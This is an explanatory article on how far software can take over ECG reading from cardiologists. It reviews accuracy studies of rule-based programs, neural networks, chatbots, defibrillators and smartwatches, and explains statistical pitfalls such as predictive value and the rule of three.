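# Dividing ECG reading between AI and cardiologists: which recordings can go unreviewed and which need a specialist

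## What does reading an ECG involve, and which parts could a machine take over?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It takes a few minutes and carries no risk. Doctors use it to look for heart attacks, rhythm disturbances, faults in how the heart conducts electricity and the side effects of drugs. In 1960, Pipberger and colleagues reported the first attempt to read ECGs by computer, according to a Japanese task force's *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*. Software now drafts an interpretation of most ECGs within seconds, and a doctor normally checks and corrects the draft, a step called the overread. The question is which recordings, if any, could go without the overread so that specialists can spend their time on the complex, urgent and borderline ones.

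### What the recording shows

The MSD Manuals, a medical reference work, describe the sequence of waves that each heartbeat leaves on the tracing. An impulse from the heart's natural pacemaker activates the upper chambers (the atria) and produces the P wave. The current then passes down to the lower chambers (the ventricles) and produces the QRS complex, usually the tallest and sharpest part of the tracing. The T wave follows as the ventricles recover. The ST segment, between the QRS complex and the T wave, is normally almost flat. A defined rise in this segment marks a STEMI (ST-elevation myocardial infarction), a heart attack that calls for immediate treatment.

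The standard resting recording, the 12-lead ECG, shows ten seconds of the heart's signal from twelve angles. For an ambulatory ECG, the patient wears a portable recorder or an adhesive patch for a day to several weeks, usually with fewer leads, to catch rhythm disturbances that come and go. This yields far more material, since a heart beating 70 times a minute beats about 100,000 times a day. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026) point out in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* that these long recordings also contain more interference and that abnormal stretches are rare. Reading an ambulatory ECG is therefore mostly a search for those stretches, whereas reading a 12-lead ECG is mostly close study of a few beats.

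### The steps of a reading

A reader first checks signal quality, because a bad recording can hide disease or imitate it. GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019), the manual for a widely used interpretation program, cites a study of 150 people in which moving the limb electrodes to the torso erased about half of the significant Q waves left by old heart attacks in the lower wall of the heart. Poor recordings are also common. *Evaluation of AI-enhanced tele-ECG response time and diagnosis* found that in a Brazilian service that reads ECGs remotely for patients with acute chest pain, about 12% of tracings were hard to read at first because of interference, lead problems or an irregular rhythm.

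Next, the reader checks the heart rate and rhythm, including whether the beats are regular and whether a P wave precedes each QRS complex, as it should when the heart's natural pacemaker sets the rhythm. The reader then checks the intervals. The PR interval runs from the start of atrial activation to the start of ventricular activation. The QRS duration is the time the ventricles take to activate, and the QT interval runs from the start of ventricular activation to the end of recovery. A QT interval that is long after correction for heart rate signals a higher risk of a dangerous rhythm.

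Interpreting wave shapes takes more judgment. A raised ST segment suggests a heart attack, but GE Healthcare cites a survey in which 91% of 6,014 healthy men in the US Air Force had some ST elevation in at least one chest lead. A reader therefore looks for supporting signs, such as a depressed ST segment in the leads that face the opposite side of the heart.

An earlier ECG from the same patient often determines how worrying an abnormality is, since one that was there last year is less alarming than a new one. The same manual describes a study of 5,673 emergency patients with suspected heart trouble. Among patients whose ECG looked suspicious but who turned out to have no cardiac condition, doctors sent home 26% of those with an earlier ECG on file and 12% of those without one.

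Last, the reader considers the tracing alongside the patient's symptoms. This step matters most when the ECG looks normal. In a study of 391,208 patients with heart attacks, the first ECG in the emergency department was normal in 30,759, or about 8%. A perfect reader, human or machine, would have correctly labelled those tracings normal even though the patients were having heart attacks.

Most of these steps are measurement and comparison, which software can do. Many overreaders never meet the patient, so taking the patient's story into account may not require a person either. In the large Brazilian tele-ECG service that *CODE-II* describes, the remote cardiologist receives the tracings (usually two to four, each 7 to 12 seconds long), the urgency category, and a questionnaire on symptoms, medicines and known diseases. Software could receive the same form. Only the doctor at the bedside can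 look at the patient and ask another question.

### Two ways for software to reach a label

A rule-based program measures the waves and applies written criteria. GE's 12SL first filters the signal, then adds up the activity across all twelve leads and marks a beat wherever the total crosses a threshold. Next, it groups beats of the same shape and builds one representative beat from the median voltage at each instant. Interference affects the median less than the average. If five beats have values of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 100 at the same point, the median is 10 and the average is 26. The program then locates the start and end of each wave on the representative beat and measures intervals, heights and durations.

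The program then applies its rules to the measurements. A normal rhythm with a PR interval of 210 milliseconds or more is labeled "1st degree AV block". For atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, the program first rules out the other main rhythms. It then checks that the spacing between beats varies by more than 15% of the average without any pattern, and that atrial activity is either very fast or not regular. Anyone who doubts a statement can trace it back to a measurement and a threshold. But early errors affect later steps, and GE Healthcare acknowledges that a mistake in finding the beats spoils all of them. Engineers still build programs this way, including one for a recent portable device described in *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Wearable 12-Lead Electrocardiographic Platform*.

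A deep neural network learns from labelled recordings instead of following written criteria. Its developers give it ECGs that each carry a label such as "atrial fibrillation". The network turns the raw waveform into a score for each possible label, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. For a new recording, each score falls between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the label applies. *Artificial Intelligence in Electrocardiography* (Elantary and Othman, 2025) describes a network trained on more than two million 12-lead ECGs from Brazil.

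The labels usually come from doctors' past reports. In the Brazilian case, language-processing software extracted the diagnoses from cardiologists' free text. A network trained on such labels learns to reproduce the cardiologists' readings, including their mistakes, unless its developers check the labels against stronger evidence, such as a scan or the patient's final diagnosis. It can pick up patterns that no one has written into a rule, but when it errs there is no explicit threshold to inspect, such as 210 milliseconds. Some programs combine the two approaches. GE, for example, added a neural network to its rule-based program in 2011 for patients with suspected heart attacks. Despite the research since then, Khera (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and the evolution of the electrocardiogram*, sees a gap between the applications researchers have developed and those clinics actually use.

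### How many ECGs, and who reads them

In 2022, 41.4 million US emergency visits (26.6%) included an ECG, according to the National Center for Health Statistics' *National Hospital Ambulatory Medical Care Survey*. Figures for all settings are rougher. Tempus, which sells ECG analysis software, gives a figure of more than 100 million 12-lead ECGs a year in the United States in *How AI is impacting electrocardiography and ECG interpretation* (2026). *Investigating the effect of clinical history before electrocardiogram interpretation* gives more than 300 million a year for Europe. Easier transmission may increase the reading workload. When one children's hospital moved to a digital system, official readings rose from 53 to 216 a month while patient numbers barely changed, according to *Improving ECG Services at a Children's Hospital*.

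Cardiologists can respond quickly when their work is well organised, so delay is a weaker argument for automation than is usually assumed. *Tele-Electrocardiography and Mortality* (Paixão, Soares and colleagues, 2026) describes a public network in Brazil that has read more than ten million ECGs from over 1,400 municipalities, with at least two cardiologists on every shift. Its median reporting time is 47 seconds for emergency ECGs and 41.5 minutes for routine ones, though a quarter of routine ECGs take longer than an hour and a half. In Rio de Janeiro, family doctors who messaged cardiologists with questions, often about ECGs, had an answer in 50 minutes on average. *What are the primary care physicians and cardiologists talking about?* gives the usual target for such services as one to seven days.

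The shortage of cardiologists is the stronger argument for having machines do some of the reading. *A Nationwide Service of Tele-Electrocardiography* (Marcolino et al., 2022) describes access to specialised heart care as precarious in most low- and middle-income countries. In the Brazilian network, 952 of the municipalities have no more than 20,000 inhabitants and a single registered ECG machine. Pooling cardiologists in one centre lets them read ECGs from such towns, but each new town adds to the same few doctors' workload.

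Experienced readers save 24% to 28% of their reading time when they start from a computer's draft, according to GE Healthcare. Most hospitals already have that saving. To save more, they would have to let some recordings bypass the reader, and normal ones are the obvious candidates. Paixão and colleagues found normal ECGs in 124,816 of 337,021 patients (about 37%) in Belo Horizonte, Brazil. Most of those patients came from primary care, so the share would probably be lower on a hospital ward. Even if flawless software took over every normal tracing, cardiologists in Belo Horizonte would still have to read well over half of their recordings.

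### Five arrangements

Software can have more or less independence from the doctor. Five arrangements, from least to most, cover the main possibilities:

1. Software drafts a report and a doctor checks every one. This is the usual practice today.
2. Software orders the queue. A doctor still reads everything, but recordings with alarming findings come first. An error costs time.
3. Software defers review. A recording with a reassuring label waits, perhaps for hours, for a human reading that still takes place. An error lasts until that reading.
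4. Software clears normal recordings. Nobody reads them, then or later. An error comes to light only if the patient falls ill or has another test.
5. Software triggers an action itself, as when an automated defibrillator delivers a shock.

The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association advise against computer interpretation without expert oversight, and GE states in its own manual that a qualified physician must review the program's output. Schläpfer and Wellens (2017) explain in *Computer-Interpreted Electrocardiograms* that an experienced reader has to confirm the result because an inexperienced doctor may miss the software's mistake and order useless tests or dangerous treatment.

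Deferring and clearing an ECG both mean that no doctor looks at it straight away, but they require different evidence. To defer safely, a hospital needs to know that no patient will come to harm during the wait, mainly from heart attacks and dangerous rhythms. To clear safely, it needs to know that no reading at any time would have helped, so it must also consider slower problems, such as a long QT interval in someone about to start a new drug, or an inherited conduction fault in a young person who feels well. Evidence for deferral is therefore not enough to justify clearing. For example, a study that finds no STEMI among tracings labelled normal supports letting them wait an hour, but provides little evidence about long QT intervals.

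### What the accuracy figures mean

Three measures recur in the evidence for all five arrangements. Sensitivity is the share of recordings with a condition that the reader detects. Positive predictive value (PPV, also called precision) is the share of recordings labeled with a condition that actually have it. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of recordings labeled free of a condition that actually are. The invented counts below show one program in three clinics. In each, it detects the condition in 90% of the recordings that have it and correctly rules it out in 90% of those that don't.

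| Per 1,000 recordings | Condition in 1% | Condition in 10% | Condition in 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition present, program detects it | 9 | 90 | 270 |
| Condition present, program misses it | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| Condition absent, program raises a false alarm | 99 | 90 | 70 |
| Condition absent, program agrees | 891 | 810 | 630 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| PPV | 8.3% | 50% | 79.4% |
| NPV | 99.9% | 98.8% | 95.5% |

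The same program's NPV falls from 99.9% to 95.5% across the columns as the condition becomes more common. A high NPV can also be nearly worthless. In the first clinic, a program that called every recording normal would have an NPV of 99%. Real clinics differ even more than these invented ones in how common a condition is. GE Healthcare contrasts two studies of patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. The syndrome was present in 2% of emergency department patients in one study and 60% of ambulance patients in the other. The program in the table would have an NPV of 99.8% in the first group and 85.7% in the second.

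A study that finds no misses can also mislead, because the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases, at the usual 95% confidence level. This is known as the rule of three. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. With no misses in 300 cases, the true rate could be as high as 1%, and with none in 3,000, it could be as high as 0.1%. A service that cleared a million recordings a year at a miss rate of 0.1% would miss a thousand patients.

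The meaning of the limit depends on which cases *n* counts. Suppose a study follows 3,000 recordings labelled normal and finds no heart attack among them. By the rule, at most about 0.1% of normal labels are wrong. But if only 50 patients in the whole study had a heart attack and the program flagged all 50, the share of heart attacks it misses could still be as high as 3/50, or 6%. Some studies lack the data to estimate the share of heart attacks missed. *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG* examined emergency patients whose ECGs the 12SL program had called normal or nearly normal, and found no STEMI on the cardiologist's reading and no final hospital diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome. The researchers collected no data on ECGs the program called abnormal, so they could not calculate its sensitivity, and they did not follow patients after the hospital visit.

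## How accurate are automated readings and the doctors who check them?

In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025) compared drafts from GE's 12SL program with doctors' final reports for 159,630 resting ECGs from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, recorded between 2011 and 2023. Doctors had changed 31.3% of the drafts.

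### What doctors change

The 31.3% includes every report whose text the doctor changed, so it isn't an error rate. Rewording a correct statement counted as much as deleting a false diagnosis of a heart attack. An unchanged report could also be wrong, because the doctor saw the draft before deciding and nobody read the tracing independently.

The figure depends on the doctors as well as the software. Half of the sample came from eight doctors who read far more ECGs than their colleagues, and the researchers excluded anyone who changed more than 95% of reports. Doctors with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of drafts, while those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%. The overall rate of changes fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023 as the hospital moved to newer versions of 12SL, though it rose to 47.6% in 2015–16. Better software probably explains part of the fall, but Chiu and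 colleagues could not separate its effect from those of staff turnover and changing habits at the hospital.

In the reports they changed, doctors deleted 44.6% of "anterior infarct" statements (heart attack damage in the front wall of the heart) and 32.0% of "inferior infarct" statements. These percentages exclude reports that doctors signed unchanged, so they must have rejected a smaller share of all "anterior infarct" statements. Across 14 terms related to ischaemia, a poor blood supply to the heart muscle, doctors made 7,290 deletions and 869 additions. In their view, then, the program's errors on these terms were mostly false alarms. Such errors waste a reader's time, but they would not lead a hospital to clear a dangerous ECG, because an ECG labelled with an infarct would go to a reader.

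Additions matter more for deciding which ECGs can go unreviewed. Doctors most often added a prolonged QT interval, in 2,565 reports (1.6% of the sample). They also added "electronic ventricular pacemaker" to 1,826 reports, and the number of reports mentioning one rose from 446 to 2,036. Counts by term can't show how many of these additions were made to automated readings that otherwise called the ECG normal, which a hospital would need to know before leaving normal ECGs unreviewed.

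### Software against a fresh reading

Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025) found in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* that about 39% of automatic readings were wrong. They studied 526 adults with heart complaints in Poland, all recorded on one model of ECG machine. Specially trained medical students read each tracing without seeing the machine's interpretation, so it couldn't influence them. Two cardiologists, who also hadn't seen it, checked the students' readings and settled differences by consensus.

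The researchers sorted 193 of the misread ECGs by type of error. The machine missed an abnormality in 112 and reported a nonexistent one in 111, so at least 30 had both errors. It missed signs of ischaemia in 43 and falsely reported them in 31. In one tracing it mislabelled a pacemaker's rhythm as atrial flutter, a fast rhythm disturbance of the atria. Errors were more common in people aged 60 or over (46%) than in younger people (32%).

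The study has weaknesses. The cardiologists were checking a student's draft, which may have influenced them, and the researchers tested agreement between students and cardiologists on only 30 tracings. The paper's totals are also slightly inconsistent, with 319 correct and 208 incorrect readings for 526 patients, and its breakdown of errors covers only 193 of the 208. More important, the study treated all errors equally, so a missed first-degree AV block, which is often harmless, counted as much as a missed heart attack. Kraik and colleagues cite an earlier study in which software misread 206 of 2,072 ECGs, or about 10%. Differences in the machines, the patients and the definition of an error probably all contribute to the gap between 10% and 39%, and neither figure is a general error rate for ECG software.

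### How well doctors do

*Accuracy of Physicians' Electrocardiogram Interpretations* (Cook et al., 2020) pooled 78 studies with more than 10,000 participants. Medical students read 42% of ECGs correctly, residents 56% and practising physicians 69%, according to a summary from NEJM. Cardiologists, including doctors still training in the specialty, read 75% correctly. Accuracy differed little between simple and complex tracings, so it isn't safe to assume that doctors read routine ones reliably.

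These figures come from tests that were often poor. According to JournalFeed's *How Accurate Is Your ECG Interpretation?*, researchers mostly wrote a test for their own study, with about ten questions and a "correct" answer based on expert consensus. Ten questions give a very imprecise score. A doctor who would read 75% of a thousand tracings correctly could easily get six or nine out of ten. Accuracy in the pooled studies ranged from 4% to 95%, according to *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information*. The cardiologists' 75% also shouldn't be compared with the 61% of machine readings that were right in Poland, because the test writers chose their tracings, while Kraik and colleagues recorded patients with ordinary heart complaints.

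Specialist status may matter less than experience. After adjusting for experience, *Physician accuracy in interpreting potential ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction electrocardiograms* found no significant difference in accuracy between emergency doctors and cardiologists reading ECGs that suggested a STEMI. Cardiologists are also unreliable on the QT interval, the finding that doctors at Cedars-Sinai most often added. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* cites a study by Viskin and colleagues in which most doctors, including many cardiologists, could not correctly identify a long QT interval. Some of the Cedars-Sinai additions may therefore have been mistakes, and both the program and the doctor may have missed some long intervals.

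### Where readers disagree

In *The interobserver agreement of ECG abnormalities using Minnesota codes* (2021), Nijpels, van der Heijden and colleagues had two cardiologists and a trained physician independently read 180 ECGs from people with type 2 diabetes. The readers used standard written criteria and had no information about the patients.

Overall agreement is the share of ECGs on which two readers give the same answer. It looks high whenever a finding is uncommon, because the readers mostly agree that it is absent. Positive agreement leaves out the ECGs on which neither reader marks the finding. If both readers mark it on *a* ECGs and only one marks it on *b* others, positive agreement is 2*a*/(2*a* + *b*). For example, if two readers each mark 10 of 100 ECGs and have only 5 in common, their overall agreement is 90%, but their positive agreement is 50%.

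| Finding | Overall agreement | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation or flutter | 96% | 87% |
| Conduction faults | 93% | 80% |
| Major ischaemic changes | 86% | 76% |
| Signs of a heart attack | 87% | 69% |
| Thickened left ventricle | 81% | 49% |
| Minor ischaemic changes | 82% | 38% |

When one reader saw minor ischaemic changes, another reader agreed only 38% of the time. Nijpels and colleagues explain that both this finding and a thickened ventricle depend on tiny voltage differences, which are hard to measure by eye. The cardiologists did not use these criteria in their daily work, which may have lowered agreement further.

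Readers also disagreed about borderline findings in *Inter-observer agreement in athletes ECG interpretation using the recent international recommendations*. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.49 to 0.75 for borderline findings and from 0.86 to 1 for abnormal ones. There were so few borderline tracings that the true value for the lowest estimate could be between 0.07 and 0.92.

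Readers also disagree about emergencies. In *Acute Coronary Syndrome Risk Prediction Using Portable Cable-Free ECG Device*, readers judged from the ECG alone whether patients had acute coronary syndrome. One reader caught 67% of the cases and another caught 98%. Agreement between pairs of readers, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.24 to 0.81.

Doctors can also be wrong when they label an ECG "normal". In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, three physicians gave the same initial reading for 71% of 310 ECGs. On 26 of the ECGs they disagreed about, at least one of them had wrongly chosen "normal". A fair test of an automated service that clears ECGs would therefore compare its misses with those of the readers it would replace.

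### What disagreement does to an accuracy score

Most studies score software against a doctor's reading, so the doctor's errors affect the software's score. Suppose that, for a yes-or-no finding, the software is right with probability *s* and the doctor with probability *d*, and that their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *sd* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*). If each is right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of ECGs, while flawless software would agree with the same doctor on 90%.

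The distortion is worse for uncommon findings. If 50 of 1,000 ECGs show a certain abnormality, a doctor might detect 45 of them and wrongly mark 19 of the other 950, for a total of 64. Software that found exactly the right 50 would match only 45 of the doctor's 64, so its sensitivity measured against the doctor's readings would be 70%, although its true sensitivity is 100%.

Errors that the AI shares with the doctor it is judged against raise the AI's score. A neural network that learned to copy this doctor exactly would score perfectly against the doctor's readings, although it would miss the same 5 abnormal ECGs and raise the same 19 false alarms. A panel of cardiologists who read independently and then settle their differences is a better reference standard than one doctor's routine report. For heart attacks, a scan of the coronary arteries is better still.

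### Neural networks that read the whole ECG

The 2020 neural network trained on Brazilian ECGs recognised six abnormalities of rhythm and conduction. Newer networks are designed to write the full report. *Artificial intelligence-based automated interpretation of images of electrocardiograms* (Khunte, Sangha and colleagues, 2026) describes ECG-GPT, which takes a picture of a 12-lead ECG and writes a diagnosis in words. One part of the network turns the image into numbers, and another, based on the language model GPT-2, turns the numbers into text. Clinics that print their ECGs on paper can therefore use it. The researchers trained it on 2.9 million ECGs and their reports from a health system in Connecticut, then tested it on 250,589 ECGs from other patients in the same system. They searched the generated reports for 26 diagnoses and found accuracy of 93% to 99%.

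Accuracy overstates a model's performance when the diagnosis is rare. ECG-GPT's accuracy for acute heart attacks was 98.5%, but only about 0.7% of the training reports mentioned one. At that rate, a program that never reported a heart attack would be right 99.3% of the time. The model's sensitivity was 71% and its PPV 25.5%. In 10,000 ECGs with the same rate of heart attacks, it would find about 50 of 70, miss 20 and raise nearly 150 false alarms. It also missed about 31% of third-degree AV blocks, in which no impulses pass from the atria to the ventricles. It did much better on common and distinctive findings such as atrial fibrillation, for which its sensitivity was 86% and its PPV 85%.

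Khunte and colleagues also give an F1 score for each diagnosis. F1 has the same formula as positive agreement, so these scores can be roughly compared with those of the human readers in the table. For atrial fibrillation, ECG-GPT agreed with the cardiologists' reports about as well as the Dutch readers agreed with one another (86% against 87%). For a thickened left ventricle, its agreement was much higher than theirs (79% against 49%). US cardiologists usually start from a software draft, and software applies the same voltage thresholds every time, so the model may have learned the older program's rule from reports that the doctors left unchanged. The higher score is therefore unlikely to mean that the model detects a thickened ventricle better than cardiologists do.

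The researchers describe results elsewhere as comparable, but some were much worse. For extra beats from the ventricles, PPV fell from 80% in Connecticut to 14% at a hospital in Houston. For a slow but otherwise normal rhythm, it fell from 90% to 11% in a large set of Brazilian ECGs. Heart rate is easy to measure, so the drop in Brazil may be because doctors there apply the label differently.

The model's results seemed to improve when it was tested against cleaner labels. On 827 Brazilian ECGs that cardiologists had specially checked, it performed better on most diagnoses than it did against the routine Brazilian labels, and it found every case of atrial fibrillation. But the published rates imply only 13 such cases, so by the rule of three its true miss rate for atrial fibrillation could still be above 20%.

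Khunte and colleagues could not compare ECG-GPT with conventional software because the hospitals had overwritten the software's original drafts with the doctors' corrections. Other evidence favours neural networks. Chiu and colleagues cite research in which a network's reports needed fewer major edits than those from conventional programs such as 12SL. Researchers have also compared 12SL directly with a network called DELTAnet. *Validation of an Automated Artificial Intelligence System for 12‑Lead ECG Interpretation* reports that a system of six networks beat conventional software on 13 of 20 patterns and did no worse on the other seven, judged against the consensus of two cardiologists.

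General chatbots can also read pictures of ECGs, but they have done badly at open-ended interpretation. *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.6 27B and Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B. The models averaged 17 points out of 100 for reading ECGs, and the best scored 20. The score combines the share of expected findings that a model mentioned with a grade for overall quality, so it is not the percentage of ECGs read correctly. ChatGPT 5.0 did better on a narrower question. Miranda, Gerardo and colleagues (2026) asked it whether a coronary artery was blocked in 176 patients with suspected STEMI, and checked its answers against X-ray imaging of the arteries. It detected 126 of 152 severe narrowings or blockages, but when it answered "no" it was right in only 20 of 46 cases. Published comparisons often use old models. For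 example, *LEAP-LLM*, from November 2026, includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024. The newest models in these tests date from May 2026, so the scores may understate what chatbots can do now.

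## Where may software already act on an ECG without review?

Some devices already act on the heart's signal before a doctor sees it. Defibrillators determine whether to deliver a shock, and watches alert their wearers to possible atrial fibrillation. These devices make mistakes, some of them often, so accuracy alone can't explain why they are allowed to work without a reviewer.

### Public defibrillators

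Automated external defibrillators (AEDs), found in places such as schools and railway stations, read the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and look for two rhythms that a shock can end. In ventricular fibrillation the ventricles quiver without pumping blood, and in rapid ventricular tachycardia they beat too fast to fill properly. The US Code of Federal Regulations, under *Automated external defibrillator system*, covers fully automated AEDs, which deliver the shock themselves, and semi-automated ones, which advise the user to deliver it. The software makes the decision in both cases, because the bystander who presses the button on a semi-automated AED cannot check the ECG.

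The American Heart Association (AHA) published minimum performance figures for automated external defibrillators (AEDs) in 1997. In *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs*, Krauthamer, Gomatam and Tovar (2010) of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explain that the figures vary by rhythm because the risks and benefits of a shock do. The table compares the AHA figures with results for two devices, one made by Philips and one by Schiller. The Philips results come from the device's FDA record, in Innolitics' *Philips HeartStart FR3 Defibrillator*. The Schiller results come from cardiac arrests treated by the Paris Fire Brigade, which Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*.

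| Rhythm | Correct decision | Minimum share correct | Philips, maker's tests | Schiller, in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Shock | Over 90% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | Over 75% | 78% | Not reported |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% | 100% | 100% |
| No electrical activity | No shock | Over 95% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Other rhythms that need no shock | No shock | Over 95% | 100% | 99.3% |

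The strictest accuracy minimum is for normal rhythms, which a needless shock could disrupt. The minimum for ventricular fibrillation is lower, even though missing it can be fatal. One likely reason is that the AED can still detect a missed case when it checks again. In Paris, rescuers continued chest compressions after a miss, and the AED analysed the rhythm again within about two minutes.

The Schiller device missed ventricular fibrillation in 35 of 692 analyses and wrongly advised a shock in 10 of 1,720. The study, which the maker co-wrote, included only patients for whom the AED had advised a shock at the first analysis. This left out anyone whose shockable rhythm it missed then, which inflates its measured sensitivity. The device was right in all 16 analyses of normal rhythm, but with so few analyses, the true error rate could be as high as 17%. AEDs do less well on some rhythms in children.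 In *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of children in cardiac arrest, the software missed 9 of 85 shockable rhythms, including 4 of 6 cases of rapid ventricular tachycardia. It wrongly advised a shock for 3 of 1,515 other rhythms.

The AHA's minimums apply to clean recordings, and chest compressions distort the signal. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* reports that compressions cut one manufacturer's detection of ventricular fibrillation from 100% to 72%. Most AEDs therefore prompt the rescuer to pause compressions while they analyse the rhythm. Some newer ones analyse it during compressions and prompt for a pause only when they need a cleaner signal. Lim, Hicks and colleagues (2026) report in *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* that one such device reaches no decision during compressions in about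 30% of analyses. The device's published accuracy excludes those analyses.

AED advice to shock is also more reliable because the devices are used on people who are much more likely than others to have a shockable rhythm. The FDA's *Product Classification* restricts AEDs sold without a prescription to suspected victims of cardiac arrest, who are unresponsive and not breathing normally. In an example from Krauthamer and colleagues, an AED detects 90% of shockable rhythms and correctly withholds a shock from 99% of the rest. Among adults in apparent cardiac arrest in hospital, 23% had a shockable rhythm, so 96.4% of its recommendations to shock would be correct. If the same AED were used on a crowd in which one person in 1,000 had such a rhythm, only about 8% would be correct.

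### Implanted defibrillators

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) makes the same decision using electrodes in or near the heart, but it treats more readily than an AED does. John (2002), in *Arrhythmia Diagnosis Following an ICD Shock*, explains that ICDs withhold treatment from a doubtful fast rhythm only briefly and eventually deliver a shock if the rate stays high. Doctors can adjust the settings to reduce inappropriate shocks, but *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* warns that this raises the risk of withholding a necessary one. A missed rhythm is more dangerous with an ICD than with an AED because the patient may be alone or asleep, with nobody to start compressions.

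Implantable cardioverter-defibrillators (ICDs) are known to give some shocks in error. Frodi, Diederichsen and colleagues (2024) followed 2,998 patients in Copenhagen for a median of 4.3 years in *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy*. Of these patients, 12.1% received at least one appropriate shock and 2.7% received at least one inappropriate shock, most often because the device mistook atrial fibrillation or flutter for a ventricular rhythm.

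Inappropriate shocks are more common with a newer type of implantable defibrillator, which has its lead under the breastbone. Boersma, Amin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* that 7.1% of patients had an inappropriate shock in the first year and 5.9% had an appropriate one. Appropriate shocks ended all 61 episodes they treated. A device can still be worth having when more patients get inappropriate shocks than appropriate ones, if the patients who get appropriate shocks would otherwise die.

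Doctors still supervise ICDs, but mostly before and after an episode. They choose the patients, program the device and review the stored episodes. In Copenhagen, 15 of 26 patients with a first inappropriate shock since 2017 had their device reprogrammed.

### Watches and handheld recorders

A smartwatch ECG usually lasts 30 seconds and has one lead. According to the FDA record on Innolitics, Apple's app gives one of five results: atrial fibrillation, sinus rhythm (the rhythm set by the heart's natural pacemaker), high heart rate, inconclusive, or poor recording.

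Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) pooled 18 studies in *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation*. The watches' software detected 86% of atrial fibrillation cases and correctly ruled out the condition in 94% of people without it. Medical staff reading the same kind of tracing detected 96% of cases and correctly ruled it out in 95% of people without it, though they found 3% of tracings hard to read.

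The software also leaves some recordings unclassified, and its measured accuracy depends heavily on how researchers count them. In one Apple Watch study in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes*, the software could not classify 27.9% of first recordings. With repeat recordings allowed, its sensitivity was 94.6% and it made no false alarms. When the researchers counted unclassified recordings as errors, sensitivity fell to 66.2%, and the software correctly identified only 73.4% of people without atrial fibrillation. A physician's review left only 1.6% of the recordings unclassified.

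Most of these studies recruited heart patients, many of whom had atrial fibrillation. Among 1,000 ordinary wearers, perhaps 20 would have it. At the pooled accuracy, excluding inconclusive results, watches would flag 17 of those 20, along with 59 people who don't have it. A doctor therefore has to check an alert before anyone starts treatment. *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs* explains that both the European and the US guidelines require either a 12-lead ECG or a doctor's review of the watch's tracing to diagnose atrial fibrillation.

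The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Electrocardiograph software for over-the-counter use* likewise defines such software as "not intended to provide a diagnosis". Makers must also test whether users understand the result and know when to seek care, according to AGORA's summary of the rule.

When the watch reports sinus rhythm, usually no doctor looks at the tracing. This is the closest thing in everyday use to an unreviewed normal ECG. The result means only that the software found no atrial fibrillation in those 30 seconds, and it doesn't rule out a heart attack. Medical services that use similar recorders may not rely on even this limited result. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Remote Monitoring After Cardiac Surgery*, Bis, Gościńska-Bis and colleagues (2026) had staff at a monitoring centre review every handheld recording from patients at home, including those the algorithm had called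 normal.

### Why clearing a normal 12-lead ECG is different

AEDs, ICDs and watches all perform a narrow task with a few possible results. AEDs and watches can also give no result when the signal is poor. AED makers have to meet a published minimum accuracy for each rhythm. With both kinds of defibrillator, the patient would usually die if treatment had to wait for a doctor.

Software that clears 12-lead ECGs could have some of these features. It needs only two outputs, "normal" and "send to a reader". The second lets it abstain, although deciding when to abstain is hard.

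To call an ECG normal, a program must rule out a heart attack, conduction faults, a long QT interval and many other abnormalities. Suppose it checks for 26 diagnoses, the number researchers looked for in ECG-GPT's reports, and each check raises a false alarm on 1% of normal ECGs. If the false alarms are independent, the program would clear only 0.99^26, or 77%, of normal ECGs and send the other 23% to a reader unnecessarily. Loosening the checks would clear more normal ECGs but miss more disease.

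There also appears to be no standard that sets a minimum detection rate for each condition a "normal" label is supposed to exclude. Writing one would be difficult because experts often disagree about findings such as minor ischaemic changes. The AHA recommends that three experts agree on the rhythm in every recording used to test an AED, which is more practical because experts can usually agree on ventricular fibrillation.

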